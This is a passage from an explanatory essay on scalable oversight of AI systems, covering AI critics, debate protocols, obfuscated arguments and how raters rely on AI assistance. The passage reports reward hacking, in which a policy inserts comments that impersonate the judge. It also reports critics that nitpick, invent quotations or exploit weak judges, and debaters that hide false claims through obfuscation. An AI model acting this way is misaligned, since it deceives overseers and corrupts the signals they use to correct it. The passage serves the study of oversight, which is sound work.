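A critique points the rater to a specific flaw, such as a malformed date that the parser accepts, and the programmer can try that date in under a minute.

It is hard to measure how much critiques help. Raters who see a list of complaints will probably report more flaws, but they may just be repeating the assistant's mistakes. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, either. Researchers can get around both problems with a *planted flaw*, an error inserted on purpose and recorded. The raters don't know what it is, so the share who report it is a true catch rate.

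Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this method on summaries that answered a question about a passage. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and the rest from people who deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters had to list every flaw they could find and score each summary from 1 to 7. Half the raters also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

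With this help, raters listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. The planted flaws are better evidence that it really helped them.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The people who had planted the flaws also judged which of the reported flaws were valid. The valid share hardly changed when raters had help, so the extra flaws they reported were about as likely to be valid as the ones they found by themselves.

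The help also lowered the average score of summaries the model had written from 5.6 to 4.9, and raised the share in which raters found any flaw from 54% to 78%. But most of the additional flaws were minor, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the model could detect flaws it did not put into words, which may explain some of these misses.

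### A critic for code

Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on work closer to the date parser. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. They used planted flaws both to train and to test it.

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They tried to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
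2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, invented a problem or nitpicked, and how good it was overall.
3. RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the overall ratings, then trained the critic.
4. When the finished critic reviewed code, a search produced 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of comments.

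The developer chooses λ. A larger value favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each setting.

The inserted bugs made critiques much easier to judge. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did badly.

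CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than people did, even though the human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times the pre-training computing power to match CriticGPT's catch rate. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had reported, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

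In one of the published examples, CriticGPT reviewed a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir". The function only checked whether the path began with that name, so it would also have accepted a folder called "safedir2". CriticGPT identified this flaw and suggested a proper check, but it then wrongly flagged opening files only for reading as a security risk.

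CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques. Having a contractor revise CriticGPT's critiques by deleting, editing or adding comments reduced both problems. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added them. The revised critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those people wrote alone, with a rate of false alarms between the two. Contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering. Contractors preferred the revised critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's unrevised critiques to human ones.

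The result closest to actual training data concerns answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% that poorly. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of showing raters the critiques, because CriticGPT had also selected which answers to recheck. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, either, so some of the 24% may be cases where the second rater believed a false criticism.

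An experiment in the paper's appendix tested whether critiques help raters choose the better action, which is the question that matters most for RLHF. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. A developer who trains a policy extensively may well face the same imbalance between policy and critic.

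### How far the results carry over

The kinds of bug used also limit what these experiments can show. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder to find than the natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to overlook some kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A rater had already caught each natural bug, which biased that set toward bugs people can find. Neither set included bugs that a model produces and everyone misses.

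These results also come from models that are several generations old and that reviewed short texts or single blocks of code, whereas today's agents change many files at once. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested a further step, in which people critique the AI's critique. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 46% correctly. People did worse than the model when they answered from scratch, but reached 53% when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued its critiques. On an English exam, with a larger model, people took about 15 minutes to critique the critiques, compared with 22 to answer the questions themselves. Adding the AI's critique raised accuracy in mathematics by only about three percentage points, and exam questions have a fixed answer, which a code change does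 not.

### What the rater and the assistant both miss

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes and 100 of them have a serious flaw. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Unaided rater | Rater with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes caught | 30 | 70 |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected | 40 | 45 |
| Changes approved | 930 | 885 |
| Flawed changes among those approved | 70 (7.5%) | 30 (3.4%) |

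The assistant more than halves the share of flawed changes among those approved, but five more sound changes are rejected. For a programmer who only wants to protect the library, that is an excellent tradeoff.

For a developer who trains the agent on these verdicts, the 30 flaws that the rater missed matter most. The 70 that the rater caught get a low reward, so the agent learns to avoid changes like them, but the other 30 get the same reward as sound work. Suppose, in the simplest case, that the agent learns to produce exactly the mix of changes that the aided rater approved, and the rater and assistant judge as before. The next 1,000 changes will contain about 34 flawed ones, and the rater will catch none of them. The catch rate falls from 70% to zero even though the rater and assistant are no worse at judging, because training has removed the flaws they could detect.

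In real training, raters are inconsistent, so they would catch a few of the 34, and the agent would still make some of its old mistakes. But a catch rate always depends on which flaws the agent currently produces, and training changes those. Some hidden flaws, such as hard-coding today's time-zone offsets, are also easier to produce than sound work, which gives the agent a reason to produce more of them.

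Some labelling procedures can hide certain flaws from human raters. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges of agents' work, people reviewed only runs in which at least one of three judges had flagged an error, and checked whether the flagged errors were real. This saved a lot of work. As the paper acknowledges, the dataset can show how many of the judges' flags are correct, but people may never see an error that all three judges miss.

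*ACT as Human* (2025) gives an idea of how large this remainder can be. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 70% of questions about medical images correctly. People could recheck 30% of its answers, enough to correct every mistake if they had known which answers were wrong. Rechecking random answers raised accuracy to 79%, and rechecking answers chosen by an AI critic raised it to between 86% and 88%. Even the best critic failed to select about 40% of the original mistakes, so these remained uncorrected.

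### From better ratings to a better policy

Wu, Nakano, Menick and their colleagues used assisted ratings to train the systems they tested. They compared those systems with people's work and with models trained only to imitate examples. These comparisons don't show how much the help contributed, because that would require a second system trained on unaided ratings. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques, and *Human-AI Complementarity* tested search evidence, but these experiments measured only how well people found flaws or gave ratings.

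McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques, but that it was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They note that this might not hold, because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make the policy worse.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this assumption with the roles reversed. A model drafted a detailed description of a short video, and a trained person watched the video and wrote a critique of what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then revised its description, and the person adjusted the critique until the description was accurate. This procedure relied on the model to write fluently and the person to observe carefully. A second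 person checked the work, and both people could earn bonuses for accuracy.

Cen and colleagues used the drafts, critiques and corrected captions to train Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles video. To see how much the critiques mattered, they repeated the training with worse critiques, including some that a language model had deliberately degraded. They scored the new captions by how many short word sequences matched the corrected captions. They also tested how often the trained model distinguished a corrected caption from the draft, where guessing would give 50%.

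| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Corrected caption recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Some errors left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| False statements inserted | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

Missed errors did almost as much damage to the captions as false ones, which is a problem for any procedure that only checks what an assistant has flagged. Critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model given the same videos, were a poor substitute for human ones. The second check by a person also made a large difference, even though the first annotators were specialists whom Cen and colleagues had selected through six rounds of exams and trained for a month.

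The trained model also beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on these measures. Some of that lead must come from style, because the scoring rewards captions worded like the ones the model learned from. The comparison between good and spoiled critiques is more informative, since every version of the model had the same chance to learn the style. It supports the assumption that more accurate and complete feedback trains a better model. But people wrote the critiques in this experiment, so it cannot show whether a policy improves when its raters read AI-written critiques.

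## Help from two assistants arguing opposite sides

A single assistant advising the programmer might omit the security hole or argue persuasively against a sound change, and the programmer would have to notice unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and rewarding the one a human judge sides with. A debater that makes a false claim gives its opponent a chance to win by exposing the error. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors expected that finding out whether debate works with human judges would take significant research.

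### One debate about the code change

In the earlier example, the programmer rated the change that lets malformed dates through 8 after fifteen minutes, but would rate it 3 after weeks of study. This time, one assistant argues for accepting the change and another argues for rejecting it.

The defender first claims that the changed function returns the right day in every time zone and still rejects invalid dates. The opponent claims that it now accepts 30 February and returns 2 March. The defender replies that a separate routine catches such dates before they reach the function. The opponent answers that this routine only checks dates typed into a form, not dates read from a file, and points to the line that calls the routine. The programmer reads that line, sees that the opponent is right, and rates the change 3.

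The programmer had to check only one fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar review of a large code change, in which the dispute narrows to which version of a library is running in production.

In training, the rating can go to the reward model as H(a), like any other assisted rating. It can also reward the debaters, for example with 0.3 for the defender and 0.7 for the opponent. Over many debates, the opponent learns to find flaws that convince the programmer, and the defender learns to avoid claims that fail when somebody checks them. If the coding agent is itself the defender, it should learn to submit changes without flaws. But the opponent gets the same reward for an invented flaw if the programmer believes it.

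### Judges who had not read the text

The first experiments used people as both debaters and judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard reading-comprehension questions and found that neither helped the judges.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debates run until the judge chose to stop. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging 28,000 characters in length, which only the debaters had read. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, and after each round gave a probability for each of the two possible answers.

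To make judges report their real beliefs without reading forever, Michael and colleagues scored them by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

Raising that probability from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 points, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds. The debaters' score depended on the probability the judge gave their side, with no penalty for length.

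In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and could write twice as much per turn. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. The study was small, with 19 people serving as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from a university debate team. It was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through.

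Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and in consultancy, where they had a single adviser. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to reduce the first kind of error and more skilled advisers to increase the second. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

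Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same hidden-text design with language models as debaters. Debate between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. This is encouraging, since training a model to win will make it more persuasive. But genuine quotations from the text give the honest side an advantage it may not have in other disputes.

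### Judges who could see everything

Any debater can give a judge who has not read the story the missing information by quoting the right sentence. If the judge can see the whole problem but lacks the skill to solve it, the judge needs help with checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, and they count the Parrish experiments as evidence for this. The early studies also differed in debate length and the debaters' experience, so whether the judge could see the passage may not fully explain their different results.

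The programmer is somewhere in between. He or she can open every file but can't read them all in fifteen minutes, so the opponent helps just by pointing to the right line. Deciding whether an encryption routine is secure would also require skill.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave smaller gains over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a weak model standing in for a human judge may be too poor at reasoning about arguments to give a useful training signal.

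Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such judges. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. This single adviser always argued for its own answer, so it was not handicapped by having to defend one it would not have chosen.

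The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well the judge identified incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
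| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

In each of the first two pairs, the debater solved about nine percentage points more problems than the judge, yet debate helped only one pair. A better predictor of whether debate helped was whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also had to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling solutions apart, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in those pairs, the experiment can't show whether either one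 alone is enough.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. This kind of improvement is better for training because training rewards whatever the judge approves. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so for rating a finished answer, one independent critique helped nearly as much as the full debate.

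### People who already have an opinion

Judges may also begin with a wrong belief, and confirmation bias can make them favour the debater who shares it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied this problem using factual disputes. Judges recorded an initial verdict, questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, then gave a final verdict. Both debaters could cite reference sources. Other judges questioned a single GPT-4o adviser with an assigned position. The study concludes that debate helps people assess disputed factual claims.

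Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One dispute was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

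Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single assistant left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group may have improved more partly because it started lower. With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who trained on these verdicts would reward the wrong side more than 40% of the time.

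Two ways of using the verdicts improved on this. When Carro and colleagues counted only judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% in the pooled sample. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the accuracy of group decisions from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case with each other did not improve accuracy further.

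Debate helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate also gives the judge a good argument for the wrong answer, which can make a weak judge do worse.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved participants' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

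### Training models to win

These experiments used debaters without further training or optimised them only lightly. Training rewards each debater for whatever persuades the judge, so ratings that are accurate at first may become less so.

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself on reading comprehension questions, with an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The training improved judges' accuracy. Debate training for a coding agent is also meant to improve the agent's own work.

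Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the rater's place. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. The stronger model both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept a solution six times, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

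Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed good at recognising correct answers for much longer, and the policy's accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more in practice than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

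The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also limited how well the critic could explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on getting solutions rejected, so it learned to nitpick. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

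With an even weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the writer of the solution reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. A rebuttal may therefore be useful in training, where it lets the policy answer false accusations, even if it adds little when someone rates a finished answer.

Another experiment tested separately whether the critic could learn to recognize the truth and whether it could learn to convince the judge of it. The critic learned to tell good solutions from bad ones when its reward was based on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

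Kenton and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies with less favourable results. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems were already easy for the model being trained, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Gould and colleagues approximated training by generating several debate contributions and selecting the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic in this way gave little further improvement.

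Mathematics is a favourable test because an answer is either right or wrong. But a code change can have many small merits and faults, so a trained critic could always find something to criticise.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In theory, a short debate could settle a very long argument. Suppose the defender supports its conclusion with ten claims, each of those with ten more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level has 100,000 claims, but the opponent chooses one claim to dispute at each level, so the judge has to check only one of the 100,000. An opponent with unlimited computing power always knows which claim is false. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how little of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few human judgements may be enough even for complex tasks.

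Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can hide an error. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, this debater breaks a false claim into so many hard pieces that nobody can find the false piece, even though both debaters know there is one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen in practice.

Her example concerns a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The defender claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but finding the factors would take far too long. The opponent therefore has to guess which range contains a factor, and guess again each time the defender divides a range further. It almost certainly ends up at a range without a factor and loses the debate, even though the defender's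 original claim is false.

A coding agent could do the same by submitting a sprawling change and defending it with hundreds of claims about separate functions. An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the defender to write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting how and why every piece of code works, which gives up most of the effort saved.

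Their own protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, removes the opponent's duty to find the flaw.

1. The *prover* makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones.
2. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim.
4. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was larger.

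Suppose one of eight claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 1/8 chance of being false and the whole argument a 100% chance of failing. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 1/8. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to 1/64, so the prover gets very little reward. Some smaller rewards also come earlier, when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent from one level to the next.

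The guarantee that an honest prover wins assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim it makes. It also assumes *stability*, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits how much each claim's probability can change separately.

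For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, at least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 99 claims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 99. An honest prover whose only argument is this fragile can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can still win against a dishonest prover when the argument is unstable, so no false argument benefits.

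That protection holds only on average over many questions. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation also grows quickly, with a factor of 2³ᑫ for q smaller claims, or about 17 million for eight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on both points for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the opponent first checks whether the argument is too fragile. If it is, the defender loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and never has to know which claims are false. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

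If the defender is lying, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false claim, so d levels catch the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 290 repetitions would catch the lie 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. These guarantees assume the person always judges the smallest claims correctly. The experiments with human judges give some reason to doubt that assumption.

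Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the human judge questions and has no other information about how the judge decides. Arguments in which every step must hold therefore still take a lot of work to check, and "this parser handles every date correctly" is naturally such an argument. The agent can make its case more robust with overlapping tests, so that one faulty test doesn't matter. But if a change is safe only when all 99 functions that call the changed code behave properly, and each of those depends on 99 more in the same way, random checks take as much work as checking them all.

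## How raters use an assistant that is sometimes wrong

The programmer still has to decide how much of the assistant's help to believe, whether it is a critique, a page of quotations or a debate. The assistant may invent a security hole in the date parser, as CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, or miss a real one. So the accuracy of the assisted rating depends both on how often the assistant is right and on how well the rater can tell when it is wrong.

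*Over-reliance* means accepting the assistant's mistakes, so that the rater does worse on those cases than they would without help. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the assistant when it is right. The same rater can do both on different cases.

### Better than before, worse than the assistant

Suppose an assistant recommends accepting or rejecting each of 100 code changes and gets 80 right. A programmer rating them alone would get 70 right. When shown the assistant's verdicts, the programmer agrees with 72 of the 80 right ones and overrules 5 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 77 correct ratings. That is seven more than the programmer would get alone, but three fewer than if the programmer had copied every verdict.

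Let p be the probability that the assistant is wrong, m the share of its right verdicts that the rater mistakenly rejects, and c the share of its wrong verdicts that the rater catches. The rater's accuracy is then

(1 − p)(1 − m) + p × c.

If the assistant is wrong with probability p, its accuracy is 1 − p. A rater who catches a share c of its mistakes and rejects a share m of its right verdicts is more accurate than the assistant only if p × c is greater than (1 − p) × m. A more accurate assistant is therefore harder to improve on, even if the rater's judgement stays the same. For example, a rater who rejects 5% of the right verdicts has to catch more than 20% of the mistakes if the assistant is wrong one time in five, and more than 95% if it is wrong one time in twenty.

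Experiments outside AI safety are consistent with this arithmetic. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 of them by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams usually did worse than the AI system alone where it was the stronger of the two, but better than either alone where the people were stronger. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, as rating does. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect.

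### Sandwiching

To find out whether assisted raters got the right answer, researchers need someone who knows it. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model with AI help, and the experts take no part until they check the result at the end. For example, someone with basic programming skills might use a chat assistant to review a change to an encryption library, and a cryptographer would then check the review. The experiment imitates a future in which no expert is available, but uses today's experts to judge how well the supervision worked.

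In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. On both tests, people with the model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues thought it helped that participants cross-examined the model, for instance by asking for particular facts before asking for an answer, or by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question.

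Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, in both the original experiment and a replication. Much of the gain may have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

That rule can work well even for people with no skill at judging AI output. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows 30 of the answers for certain, including 10 that the model gets wrong. Following the rule gives 80 correct answers, even if the person never finds a flaw in what the model wrote. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can. The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations.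 Recchia and colleagues also accept that the rule doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY.

### Questions on which the rater knows little

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

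In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, talked to an OpenAI model (identified as GPT-4 in one place in the paper and GPT-3.5 in another) for as long as they liked, and then revised their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

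People in the second study had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without AI help.

| Study | What participants had | Correct |
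|---|---|---|
| First | Their own first guess | 55% |
| First | A conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | The conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second | The model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Second | Online research only (ten people) | 73% |
| Both | The model alone | 75% |

In the first study, participants in the two assisted groups were right 71% of the time overall, significantly less often than the model. The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (38%) still answered correctly. Participants must therefore have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. By the formula above, raters who reject 18% of the right answers from a model with 75% accuracy need to catch 54% of its mistakes to match the model's accuracy.

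Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong. It also made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, the conversation would have moved an undecided person to about 83% confidence in the model's answer, compared with 74% if they had read both arguments. Because the model was usually right, this caution made participants' stated probabilities slightly less accurate.

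The 72 successes also depended on the model's weaknesses. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

The suggested research questions in the second study made no significant difference, perhaps because many of them were unhelpful. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the suggestions (72%, against 74% without them), but the 39 later participants did not.

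More worryingly, people became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer about contract law may contain five true statements and one false one, and the reader may grow more confident each time they confirm a true one. Similarly, a programmer might check that the agent's note describes the time-zone bug accurately and then trust the fix more, although the note doesn't cover malformed dates.

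The ten people who worked without AI did about as well as everyone else on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The model's answer may have held good researchers back, but a larger study would be needed to test this.

Recchia and colleagues expect this bias even without an assistant, whenever raters know, or think they can guess, what the model claims. Raters in RLHF are normally in this position, because the code change on their screen already amounts to a claim that the bug is fixed.

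### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

If people rarely improve on an AI system that is better than they are, they could rate only the cases where the AI is no better than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study whose search evidence came up earlier, divided the work this way and also gave the raters AI assistance. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was factually accurate. Specially trained raters supplied the reference labels, three per sentence.

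The AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 36 of 40 remaining runs gave a verdict of accurate, the confidence was 90%.

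The first mechanism, *hybridization*, uses the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks people. Across all the sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several ordinary raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

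Hybridization catches mistakes only where the AI's confidence is low. The published percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it rated with high confidence. People never saw those sentences, so more than half of the AI's mistakes went into the final ratings unchecked.

The second mechanism gives people an AI assistant for the 280 uncertain sentences. This might easily backfire, because the assistant is the same AI rater, which is less accurate than people on those sentences. The researchers showed different parts of its output to separate groups of about 72 raters each.

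| What the rater saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, with a confidence score | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
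| Two opposing analyses | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

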